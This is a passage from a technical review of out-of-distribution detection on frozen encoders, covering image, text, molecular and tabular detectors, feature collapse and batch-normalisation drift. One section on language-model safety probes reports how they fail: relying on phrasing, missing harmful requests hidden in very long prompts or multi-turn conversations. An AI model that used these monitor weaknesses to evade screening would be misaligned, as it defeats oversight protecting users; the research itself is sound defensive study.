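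| Outliers per class | CIFAR-10 images, frozen | CIFAR-10 images, fine-tuned | Bacterial DNA, frozen | Bacterial DNA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.987 | 0.750 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.995 | 0.790 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.822 | 0.885 |

In the DNA task, the unfamiliar sequences come from classes of bacteria discovered after 2016. Fine-tuning helped in every row. Its advantage barely shrank on DNA as the number of example outliers grew, but on images it fell from 10 points to 2, so the examples made up for most of what the frozen encoder lacked there.

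### Why class labels help

Fine-tuning on labelled classes pulls the members of each class together and pushes the classes apart. This leaves empty space between the classes, where an unfamiliar input can stand out.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured this in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, using news items sorted by topic. In the frozen model, topic centres were on average 3 degrees apart, while a typical item lay 9 degrees from the centre of its own topic, so the topics overlapped almost completely. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were 89 degrees apart and a typical item lay 34 degrees from its own topic's centre.

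The effect on detection depended on whether the unfamiliar texts were near or far. When Uppaal and colleagues held back some of the news topics as unfamiliar, the frozen model's Mahalanobis AUROC was only 0.550, against 0.877 after fine-tuning. Nearest-neighbour distance did better on both, with 0.816 and 0.925. (The published figures for two of the three fine-tuning methods are identical in every column, so one row may be a copy, but the third method gives almost the same result.)

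The frozen model was better than fine-tuned versions at detecting texts from a different source altogether. It separated newsgroup posts from seven other datasets with AUROCs of 0.988 or more. On one of these datasets, a version of the model scored 0.955 after one pass of fine-tuning and 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues explain that the frozen model places each source of text in its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the familiar cluster into classes, and the model then tends to map unfamiliar texts into the space between those classes, closer to the familiar texts than before.

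### Two detectors without labels

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested whether newer encoders still need this help. They kept every encoder frozen and used no class labels. Without labels there are no class averages, so their first detector measures the distance from a single, global average:

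$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here $z$ is the new embedding, $\mu$ is the average of the familiar embeddings, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The constant $\lambda = 0.0001$ keeps the inverse stable.

An example with two numbers per embedding shows what this score can miss. Suppose familiar inputs form two classes, centred at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, each with a variance of 1 in both directions. Across both classes, the variance is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

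| Unfamiliar input | Distance to nearest class average | Global distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0 |
| (0, 4), off to one side | 25 | 16 |

Familiar inputs have an average global distance of 2. The global score therefore ranks the input between the classes as the most typical possible, even though it resembles neither class. The score detects unfamiliar inputs only if they differ from the average in directions where familiar inputs vary little.

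The second detector, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model with about 8 million weights, which Barkley's team trains to remove noise added to familiar embeddings. This teaches the model in which direction familiar embeddings become more common and how steeply. For a new embedding, ReSCOPED calculates the ratio between the steepness at that point and how quickly the steepness changes nearby. Familiar inputs tend to have similar ratios, so ReSCOPED flags inputs whose ratio is unusually high or low.

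Training the small model takes two minutes on one graphics processor. If the familiar embeddings formed a round, bell-shaped cloud, the ratio would be proportional to the global Mahalanobis distance. The two detectors can disagree when the cloud has a more complicated shape.

### The effect of scale on images

Barkley and colleagues ran both detectors on 59 encoder-task pairs. Their hardest image tests used photographs from 200 ImageNet categories as familiar images and two sets of similar photographs, SSB-hard and NINCO, as unfamiliar images. The encoders in these tests were three sizes of DINOv3, which was trained on images without labels.

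| DINOv3 encoder | SSB-hard: Mahalanobis | SSB-hard: ReSCOPED | NINCO: Mahalanobis | NINCO: ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 |

Larger encoders made both detectors much better and narrowed the average gap between them from 0.093 with the small encoder to 0.005 with the large one. Familiar embeddings also spread out more as the encoder grew, but in the team's plots of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar ones moved even further outwards.

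A larger encoder did not always help. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell slightly, from 0.997 with the small encoder to 0.983 with the large one. Pretraining also mattered. On the same task, the AUROC rose from 0.761 to 0.829 to 0.990 across three generations of DINO encoders, all of the same base size.

The frozen encoders nearly matched the fine-tuned ones of 2021. On the original test, with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 with the large DINOv3, compared with 0.962 for the best fine-tuned transformer. With the two datasets swapped, global Mahalanobis distance reached 0.970, compared with 0.985, which means the frozen encoder put twice as many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

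Barkley and colleagues also tested an older vision transformer of the same design as one that Fort and colleagues had fine-tuned. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, it scored 0.869 frozen and without labels, while the fine-tuned version had scored 0.984. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the two had somewhat different pretraining and the 2021 score also used class averages. Still, the 2021 advice looks reasonable for the encoders of its time. The DINOv3 results show that a frozen encoder can do well on near inputs, but nobody in this comparison fine-tuned DINOv3, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would still help.

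### The effect of scale on text

The text experiments used CLINC150 and SST. CLINC150 consists of short requests to a virtual assistant, and the unfamiliar ones are about topics the assistant doesn't support. In SST, the familiar texts are film reviews and the unfamiliar ones come from other collections, so the two groups differ more than in CLINC150.

| Encoder and detector | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
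| Frozen BERT, Mahalanobis | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Frozen BERT, ReSCOPED | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Best fine-tuned BERT method | 0.821 | 0.981 |
| Frozen Qwen3-0.6B, Mahalanobis | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Frozen Qwen3-1.7B, Mahalanobis | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Frozen Qwen3-4B, Mahalanobis | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Frozen Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED | 0.900 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, frozen Qwen3-4B beats the best fine-tuned BERT method by 8 points. But the two differ in encoder as well as training, and Qwen3-4B is much newer and has roughly 36 times as many weights as BERT. Comparing it with a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B would show whether freezing hurts performance. The three Qwen3 models give cleaner evidence about scale because all are frozen, and their AUROC rises with model size from 0.856 to 0.903.

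The table also omits the kind of fine-tuning that Fort and colleagues recommended. The best BERT method trained the model to fill in missing words in the familiar texts and to distinguish those texts from an auxiliary collection. It didn't use topic labels, which produced the separate clusters in RoBERTa.

On SST, ReSCOPED's score rose with the size of the Qwen3 model, from 0.764 to 0.876 and then 0.949, while the score for Mahalanobis distance changed little. Frozen BERT with Mahalanobis distance scored higher than any of the Qwen3 models, and fine-tuned BERT scored highest.

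Barkley and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a text, which may have limited their text results. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that familiar and unfamiliar texts can have the same average even when their tokens differ. For example, a text with token values of 1 and −1 has the same average as one with two zeros, so no detector that receives only the average can separate them.

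### Do the detectors measure the right thing?

In a 2025 critique, Li and colleagues argued that neither uncertainty nor feature distance measures whether an input comes from another distribution, and they ran several experiments to support this.

One experiment used a small network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the unfamiliar class. The network classified 95% of familiar images correctly, but Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs.

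To study uncertainty, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that contain several objects. A classifier is rightly unsure how to label these, even though they are familiar. When only these photographs made up the familiar group, the AUROC for distinguishing them from unfamiliar images fell to around 0.6. Across 14 image models and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold on maximum class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

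They then asked how much of the failure was due to the features and how much to the detector. For each model, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and tested it on held-out examples. They call it an oracle because it learns from outliers that a real detector would not have. They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible, meaning no detector using the same features could avoid it.

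That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier is not the best possible detector. In the two-class example above, if the unfamiliar inputs cluster around $(0, 0)$, no straight line separates them from the familiar ones, and a linear oracle does no better than chance. Distance to the nearest class average still separates them quite well. The oracle's error may therefore overestimate how much information is missing from the features.

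Mahalanobis distance also fails because it uses every direction in the embedding, including many that are irrelevant to the outliers in question. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to select only the most useful directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions that suited one kind of outlier worsened detection of other kinds.

A one-dimensional example shows how much information about the outliers can improve detection. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve around 2, both with variance 1. The Mahalanobis score of a value $z$ is $z^2$, which is the same for −2 and 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. If we know that the outliers are on the positive side, we can use $z$ itself as the score, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. Better estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would not close this gap.

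ReSCOPED faces a similar objection, because what counts as typical depends on the quantity measured. In a Gaussian distribution over 10,000 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, nearly all points lie about 100 units from the centre. A point exactly at the centre is therefore very unusual in its length, but the average of its coordinates is 0, which is entirely typical. Li and colleagues argue that any choice of quantity is a judgment about which differences matter.

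The obvious remedy, providing example outliers, also has limits. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unfamiliar" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. In another experiment, they trained a whole network to be uncertain about outliers, and its accuracy on shifted images of familiar classes fell by more than 10%. A side head on a frozen encoder would avoid this loss of accuracy.

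### Weighing the critique against scaling

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of model size, using twelve models that ranged from a small convolutional network to the largest DINOv2. Detection improved with size. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of near outliers, maximum class probability wrongly accepted 83% of outliers with the smallest network and 56% with the largest DINOv2. But the linear oracle still had an error of more than 5% on the largest model, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle on every model.

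These findings agree with the DINOv3 results more than the two papers' titles suggest. Both teams found that larger, better-pretrained encoders make detection easier. Both also found that some errors remain at the largest size. For example, an AUROC of 0.865 on SSB-hard means more than 13% of pairs are in the wrong order. The remaining errors are not directly comparable because the test sets differ.

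The critique is weakest for encoders pretrained at large scale. Training only on airplanes, cats and trucks doesn't require a network to learn what a dog looks like, but an encoder pretrained on a huge and varied collection has probably learned it. Irrelevant directions remain a problem, because the global Mahalanobis score still gives weight to all of them.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. They tested two detectors, which could perform similarly and still both fall well short of what the features allow. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) found in *MaRS* that the choice still mattered for medical images. Their detector trains a small autoencoder on frozen embeddings and applies Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction errors. It beat standard confidence, distance and reconstruction scores across three types of medical image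 and several encoder sizes. Running the linear oracle on DINOv3 embeddings of SSB-hard would show how much detection could still improve on that dataset.

Some of the benefit of scale may also come from exposure to the "unfamiliar" images during pretraining. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply among models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of those outliers, while accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. This is no problem for a user whose unfamiliar inputs are common on the web, but it makes the results less reassuring for inputs that are new to everyone, such as a newly synthesized ring system.

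### What would have to hold for molecules

The scaling result would carry over to molecules only if the encoder's pretraining preserved the details that make a molecule unfamiliar. Frozen molecular features are often weak for predicting properties, which is not encouraging, although detection needs different information. Pooling also matters, because averaging atom vectors can hide differences just as averaging tokens can.

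The unfamiliar molecules would also have to differ from familiar ones in directions where the familiar ones vary little. Differences in molecular size may not meet this condition. In one of DrugOOD's size splits, the training molecules come in 190 different sizes. A global Mahalanobis score gives little weight to a direction with so much variation, so it could miss a shift that counting atoms would detect.

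Small datasets can also inflate the score. With 475 familiar molecules and embeddings of 512 numbers, the familiar data vary in at most 474 directions. In the remaining 38 or more, the estimated variance is the constant $\lambda$, or 0.0001, so the formula multiplies any squared deviation by 10,000. Even a new molecule of a familiar kind could then get a huge score. To reduce this problem, a team could use a larger $\lambda$ or add unmeasured molecules to the familiar set, since the method needs no labels.

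Finally, detection would have to keep improving at the sizes molecular encoders reach. MiniMol is about half the size of the small DINOv3 and was pretrained on 6 million molecules, whereas DINOv3 was pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. With the small DINOv3, detection was weakest and the two detectors disagreed most. However, molecules are much simpler than photographs, so a smaller encoder may be enough.

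The closest molecular evidence comes from the baselines in the Mole-PAIR experiments, where He and colleagues found Mahalanobis AUROCs of 0.503 to 0.918 with MiniMol and 0.562 to 0.826 with Uni-Mol. Results varied widely by detector. On ZINC scaffold with MiniMol, for example, the six baselines ranged from 0.359 to 0.638. Barkley and colleagues saw detectors' results differ on their weaker encoders, so molecular encoders may be similarly weak. But He and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distances inside a property classifier, not on the original embeddings.

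Uni-Mol had a higher Mahalanobis score than MiniMol on all five scaffold splits, but the trained Mole-PAIR head did better with MiniMol on those splits. The two encoders differ in input and pretraining as well as size, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

Graber and colleagues applied detectors directly to frozen embeddings from the protein-binding model GEMS. The detectors did worst on the CASF2016 benchmark. The team's similarity analysis places that benchmark closer to the training data than the held-out protein families, so the data closer to training were again the hardest to detect. The team tested only one size of GEMS, so the results don't show whether model size affects detection.

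A direct test would apply the global Mahalanobis score to the original embeddings from several sizes of one molecular encoder, all pretrained on the same data. The familiar and unfamiliar molecules would be matched on atom count. Graphium, for example, comes in more than one size. The detector needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, so most of the computation would go into producing the embeddings.

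## When a head on frozen features fails

A head on a frozen encoder can fail because the encoder has discarded information the head needs. It can also fail when that information is present, if the head has learned a cue that works only on its training data. In both cases, the head may look good in development and perform poorly in use, but the fixes are different.

### Inputs with identical embeddings

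Suppose an encoder $f$ gives the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same embedding, $h$. For every head $s$,

$$s(f(x_1)) = s(h) = s(f(x_2)).$$

The two inputs therefore get the same score, however large the head is and however much data it trained on. A committee of heads has the same blind spot. If the correct answers are $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the head predicts $p$ for both, its average squared error is

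$$\frac{(p-y_1)^2+(p-y_2)^2}{2} = \left(p-\frac{y_1+y_2}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y_1-y_2}{2}\right)^2 \ \ge\ \left(\frac{y_1-y_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

The best the head can do is predict the midpoint.

Enantiomers, mirror-image molecules with the same atoms, bonds and distances between atoms, are a real example. *GSF-χ* (Xie, Wang and Qiu, 2026) cites thalidomide, one form of which binds the protein cereblon about ten times as strongly as the other, a difference of about 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A head that receives the same embedding for both forms must make the same prediction for both, so its root-mean-square error over the pair is at least about 0.5 on that scale, or a factor of about 3 in binding strength.

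Reflecting a molecule doesn't change the distances between its atoms or the sizes of its bond angles, so an encoder that uses only these quantities gives the molecule and its mirror image the same embedding. Xie and colleagues note that the 3D encoding in Uni-Mol has this limitation. Unless handedness enters the network in some other way, a Mole-PAIR head on Uni-Mol can't learn to flag the mirror image of a familiar molecule. Gaiński, Koziarski and colleagues (2023) write in *ChiENN* that typical graph networks can't distinguish the two forms either.

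Fine-tuning would not help such an encoder, because the two embeddings are identical whatever the weights are, so the architecture or the input has to change. ChiENN adds a layer that is sensitive to the order of an atom's neighbours, and GSF-χ gives the network a value of +1 or −1 for each source of handedness. Xie and colleagues tested GSF-χ on molecules whose handedness comes from an axis rather than a single atom. It predicted which way a compound rotates polarised light with 77.8% accuracy. In an earlier evaluation on the same kind of molecule, DimeNet++, which uses distances and unsigned angles, scored 50.0%, the same as chance.

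### Testing with matched pairs

Overall accuracy can hide this failure. In published results that Xie and colleagues collected, DimeNet++ correctly sorted 65.7% of molecules into the two standard classes of handedness. It may have benefited from other features that happen to correlate with the class, or from computer-generated shapes that are not exact mirror images. The encoder in *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021), which uses twist angles around bonds, reached 98.5%.

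Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks*, tested two models that predict which of 138 descriptors, such as "fruity", apply to a molecule's smell. On 11 pairs of mirror-image molecules, OpenPOM, a 2D graph network, made identical predictions for both members of every pair, while a fine-tuned Uni-Mol2 made different ones. This difference is hard to see from their AUROCs for predicting descriptors on these pairs, which were similar at 0.799 for OpenPOM and 0.826 for Uni-Mol2.

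In 34 cases a descriptor applied to only one member of a mirror-image pair, and Uni-Mol2 gave the correct member the higher probability in 19 of them. That is 56%, with a confidence interval of 45% to 69%, so its ranking of the two may be no better than chance. Han and colleagues also generated each molecule's 3D shape separately instead of reflecting one to get the other, so some of the differences between predictions may come from the shapes rather than from handedness. Giving the model two generated shapes of the same molecule would show how much its predictions vary with shape alone.

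Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, tested ten kinds of chemical edit with 1,000 matched pairs each. They trained boosted decision trees to tell the original molecules from the edited ones, using frozen embeddings from encoders that take SMILES text. With pretrained encoders, the trees detected most kinds of edit but not changes in handedness. With an untrained encoder, they detected those changes. SMILES marks handedness with @ or @@. The untrained encoder's random weights preserve the difference between the two symbols, but pretraining had led the other encoders to discard it.

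The encoders also made the opposite mistake, often giving two SMILES spellings of the same molecule very different embeddings. A distance-based detector could therefore flag a familiar molecule just because of its spelling.

The trees rely on differences that are consistent across many pairs, so a poor score doesn't prove that the embeddings are identical. *SenCos-GEM* (2026) measures the distance between every two embeddings in a family of 2, 4, 8 or 16 molecules that differ only in handedness at one or more atoms, using 500 families of each size. A distance of zero means the two embeddings are identical, while a small positive distance has to be compared with the distance between the embeddings of two shapes of the same molecule. Neither the tree test nor the distance test needs property measurements, so a team can run both before it trains a head.

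### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps distinct inputs to the same or nearly the same features. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that the features of an unfamiliar input may then lie among those of familiar inputs, so a detector that relies on a distance score would miss it.

Ordinary classifier training encourages a model to discard differences within a class, because they do little to help it tell classes apart. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes earlier findings that, late in training, the variation within each class vanishes and the averages of $C$ classes span only $C-1$ dimensions. With two classes, such as active and inactive molecules, that would leave one dimension. The paper reports that this collapse is particularly severe when all the training data come from a single domain.

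High test accuracy does not rule out collapsed features. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks to separate two crescents of points. Both were about 99% accurate, although the features of one had collapsed.

Most remedies try to preserve distances during training. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual condition, called a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

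$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2)\ \le\ \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\ \le\ L_2\, d(x_1,x_2), \qquad L_1 > 0.$$

Here $d$ is a meaningful distance between inputs. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound keeps similar inputs together. A common way to enforce both is to build the network from residual layers, $f(x) = x + g(x)$, and limit $g$ so that its output changes by at most a fraction $c < 1$ of any change in its input. Then

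$$\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert x_1-x_2\rVert-\lVert g(x_1)-g(x_2)\rVert\ \ge\ (1-c)\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert.$$

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by rescaling each weight matrix according to the most it can stretch any vector. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) extends this to batch normalisation, a standard layer type that can otherwise stretch differences up to about twelvefold. A gradient penalty directly constrains how fast the features change with the input, but takes more computation.

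The guarantee is weak in practice. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only 1/1,024 of the original distance. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) notes that most researchers get better results with $c$ above 1, where the lower bound disappears, and that layers that shrink an image also cause collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that $d$ can also be hard to choose for complex data. If $d$ compares only the 2D structures of molecules, mirror-image molecules are at distance zero, so giving them identical embeddings satisfies the constraint.

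In image experiments, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that training the encoder with a reconstruction loss did not prevent collapse. Features that did not help to separate the classes could still disappear completely. This is a reason to test jointly trained molecular models with matched pairs too, instead of assuming that reconstruction has preserved every detail. Bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Preserving more information can also do harm. When a digit classifier in the same study was forced to retain colour, which was irrelevant to the task, it performed worse on shifted data.

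All these methods require retraining the encoder. Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid this by attaching the head to an earlier layer of the frozen network. For each layer, they divide the variance within classes by the total variance. They rule out layers with a ratio below 0.2, which they treat as a sign of collapse, and choose the remaining layer whose class averages best classify new inputs. On image classifiers, this method matched or beat detectors that needed retraining. Using an earlier layer can't recover information that never entered the network, such as a molecule's handedness when the encoder uses only distances.

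A team could also give the head a fingerprint along with the embedding, which would supply the missing information without changing the encoder. Fingerprints did distinguish mirror images in Sieben and Zimmermann's tests. Fine-tuning might restore a distinction that pretraining removed, but only if the new labels depend on it. Sieben and Zimmermann found that training their whole models on each property was no better than training a head alone, though they do not report repeating the handedness test afterwards.

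### FoMo-X: heads trained on simulated data

*FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) attached several heads to one frozen model, and only some kept working on real data. The frozen model, FoMo-0D, detects outliers in tables of numbers. Given a sample of normal rows, it scores how likely a new row is to be an outlier, without training on that table. Its developers pretrained it entirely on simulated tables, in which the normal rows come from one to five bell-shaped clusters and the outliers come from wider versions of the same clusters.

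Klüttermann and colleagues froze the encoder and the original outlier head, then trained small side heads on the embedding of the new row. They again used only simulated tables, because a simulator can supply labels that real data lack.

One head estimates how unstable the base model's prediction is. The usual method is to repeat the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measure the spread. The team did this ten times for each row of the simulated data, then trained the head to predict the logarithm of the spread from a single pass. Another head labels each row as surely normal, likely normal, likely outlier or surely outlier. Together the two heads added less than 2% to the running time.

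The team also tried two heads that each make one prediction for a whole table. One predicts the base model's AUROC on that table, so users could judge whether to trust the model before they have any labels. The other predicts the threshold that gives the best F1 score, a measure that balances missed outliers against false alarms. The real data were 47 tables from ADBench, a benchmark for outlier detection.

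| What the head predicts | Rank correlation, simulated data | Rank correlation, real data |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of repeated predictions | 0.99 | Above 0.90 on most tables |
| Best threshold for a table | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of the base model on a table | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The AUROC head was useless on real data. The threshold head kept some of its ability to rank tables, but its thresholds were usually too low. Rescaling them partly corrects this bias, but that requires labelled real data and can't improve the ranking.

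The four-tier head is harder to judge because real tables don't come with correct tier labels. On one table, 0.6% of the "surely normal" rows were outliers, compared with 15% of the "likely normal" rows, so the distinction was useful there. Across ADBench, the tiers were clearest where the base model was already accurate and users least needed a warning.

Klüttermann and colleagues conclude that the AUROC head relied on patterns in the simulated data that real data lack. They compared general properties of the simulated and real tables and found many real tables in regions that the simulated ones barely covered. They also suggest that properties of a whole table are harder to predict than those of a single row.

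The heads also differ in what they predict. Spread is a property of the frozen model, so the head that predicts it is still copying the same computation on real data. AUROC depends on which rows people have labelled as outliers. In the simulator, outliers always lie where normal data are rare, but a fraudulent payment in a real table may look ordinary, and the embedding may then lack the information needed to predict AUROC. Two more heads could help separate these explanations. One would predict the average spread for a whole table, and the other would predict whether the base model is wrong about a single row.

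More tables from the same simulator are unlikely to help, because the AUROC head already did well on them. Klüttermann and colleagues propose a more varied simulator or further training on real tables, but note that few suitable real tables exist.

### Probes on language models

Developers use similar heads, called probes, to screen requests to language models. For each token, a language model computes vectors of numbers called activations. A probe takes these as input and estimates whether the request is harmful. The probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

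In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven frozen language models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. On two other collections of harmful prompts, they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts as harmful.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless and kept the grammar and length the same. Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% after the team rephrased them, so the probes had evidently relied on phrasing. The probes also reacted to individual words, and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

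A larger head, larger language models and earlier layers did not fix this. A probe with 100 hidden units did about as badly on the harmless versions as a linear one. The problem comes from the training data. If every harmful prompt comes from one collection and every harmless one from another, any difference in style between the collections predicts the label, and nothing in training pushes the probe to use meaning instead. More prompts from the same two collections would have the same flaw.

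When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models' answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time. This suggests that the models can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but adding the question changes the activations, so the result doesn't prove that the probe's input contained that distinction.

Google DeepMind's report on its own probes gives clearer evidence that the information was present. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini. One probe design, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens, was trained on short prompts and missed 10% of short harmful requests but 88% of those placed inside very long prompts of up to about a million tokens.

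Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens dilutes the signal in long prompts. Suppose that each of 50 harmful tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 500 tokens the average is 0.1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 500,000 tokens the average is about −1, so the probe misses the same request.

Retraining this design on long prompts cut the missed share to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. A different design, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest score, missed 3.0% after training only on short prompts. The language model stayed frozen, so its activations must have contained the information all along. Taking the highest score risks more false alarms on long prompts, because they contain more windows. One probe of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

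No design did best on every kind of input. The probe Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments still missed 26% of harmful multi-turn conversations, although its training data included such conversations. They conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data. In their table, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a lower weighted error (2.04%) than the probe (2.50%) that they say outperformed every language model they used as a classifier. Using the probe for clear cases and passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either alone.

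Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used far more training data. Their probe for Reflection AI's Beam model has about 350,000 weights, and they trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces in held-out conversations. A separate language model that read the text detected 72.7%.

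Each piece has its own label, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it get different labels even though they share a topic. This makes topic a much less useful cue. But a language model assigned the labels, so the 93.1% partly measures agreement with that model. The result also applies only to Beam, and a probe for another language model would need its own training and testing.

### Telling the two failures apart

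If a head does badly on a new kind of input, a team can train a fresh head on labelled examples of that kind, with the encoder still frozen, and test it on further examples. If the fresh head does well, the frozen features contained the information and the first head had used the wrong cue. Google DeepMind in effect got this result when it retrained its averaging probe on long prompts. If the fresh head also fails, the team should try a more flexible head and an earlier layer before concluding that the encoder has lost the information.

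A team can check for a bad cue before deployment by leaving one kind of shift out of training and testing the head on it. If the head has learned only what distinguishes the outliers it trained on, its AUROC should fall sharply on the held-out shift. He and colleagues did not run this test for Mole-PAIR.

The held-out test also needs enough examples. If a head catches all 30 unfamiliar molecules in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a head that misses 10% would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. With 300 molecules and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1%.

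Fine-tuning the encoder on the original data is unlikely to remove a bad cue, because the cue still predicts the training labels. Adding examples where the cue predicts the wrong label is more likely to help. If a detector of unfamiliar molecules relies on small size, for instance, these examples would include familiar molecules that are unusually small and unfamiliar ones of ordinary size.

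## Adapters that change behaviour while the weights stay frozen

A warning head that relies on a misleading cue gives poor warnings, but it can't make the original predictions any worse. In-line adapters can, because they change the network's outputs even though the pretrained weights stay frozen.

### When the original prediction stays exactly the same

Write the working predictor as

$$\hat y(x) = g_{\phi_0}\big(f_{\theta_0,\,b}(p(x))\big).$$

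Here $p$ is the preprocessing that turns a molecule's record into the encoder's input, and $b$ is any numbers the encoder stores besides its weights. A side head's weights do not appear in this formula, so training the head cannot change the prediction for any molecule. Testing could not establish this, because a test covers only a limited number of molecules.

The argument holds only if everything else in the formula stays the same. The side head must not pass anything back into the network, including gradients during training. A multi-head committee also breaks the condition, even though the encoder is frozen, because it replaces the original prediction with the mean of several new heads.

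Preprocessing is easy to change by accident. If a team updates its chemistry software for the new warning head, the new version might write SMILES differently or generate different 3D shapes. If the old predictor uses the same software, its inputs would then change too.

Reducing numerical precision can also change predictions. Suppose a predictor labels a molecule active if its probability exceeds 0.5, and gives one molecule a probability of 0.5001. When the team adds the warning head, it switches the whole model to 16-bit numbers to save memory. Between 0.5 and 1, the standard 16-bit format has steps of about 0.0005, so 0.5001 rounds to 0.5 and the label changes to inactive. Few molecules lie so close to the threshold, but the predictions are no longer identical for every input.

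A simple check is to run the predictor on a fixed file of molecules before and after adding the head, and compare the outputs digit by digit. This can catch an accidental change in software or precision.

### How a "frozen" network can drift

Batch normalisation is a common type of layer that rescales each feature $h$ using an average $m$ and a variance $v$. In evaluation mode, the layer uses stored values:

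$$z = \frac{h - m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

In training mode, it uses the average and variance of the current batch of inputs instead, and it also updates the stored values. For the average, the update is

$$m \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,m + \rho\, m_{batch}.$$

The stored average is not a trainable weight and is updated without gradients, so switching off the gradients doesn't stop the updates. The layer also has to be in evaluation mode.

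Suppose a feature has a stored average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the original head calls a molecule active if $z > 1$. A team freezes every weight but leaves the network in training mode while it trains a warning head. The training molecules are unusually large, and for them $h$ has an average of 4 and a variance of 1. With $\rho = 0.1$, this is what happens to a molecule with $h = 3$ when the network returns to evaluation mode:

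| Batches processed | Stored average | $z$ | Original head's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | active |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.60 | active |
| 7 | 2.09 | 0.91 | inactive |
| 50 | 3.98 | −0.98 | inactive |

Comparing only the trainable weights before and after would show no difference, so the comparison also has to include the stored averages and variances. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes its statistics from one input at a time and stores none, so it can't drift this way.

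Training mode also makes each molecule's embedding depend on the other molecules in its batch, even if the drifted averages are discarded. A warning head trained on these embeddings would receive different ones once deployed.

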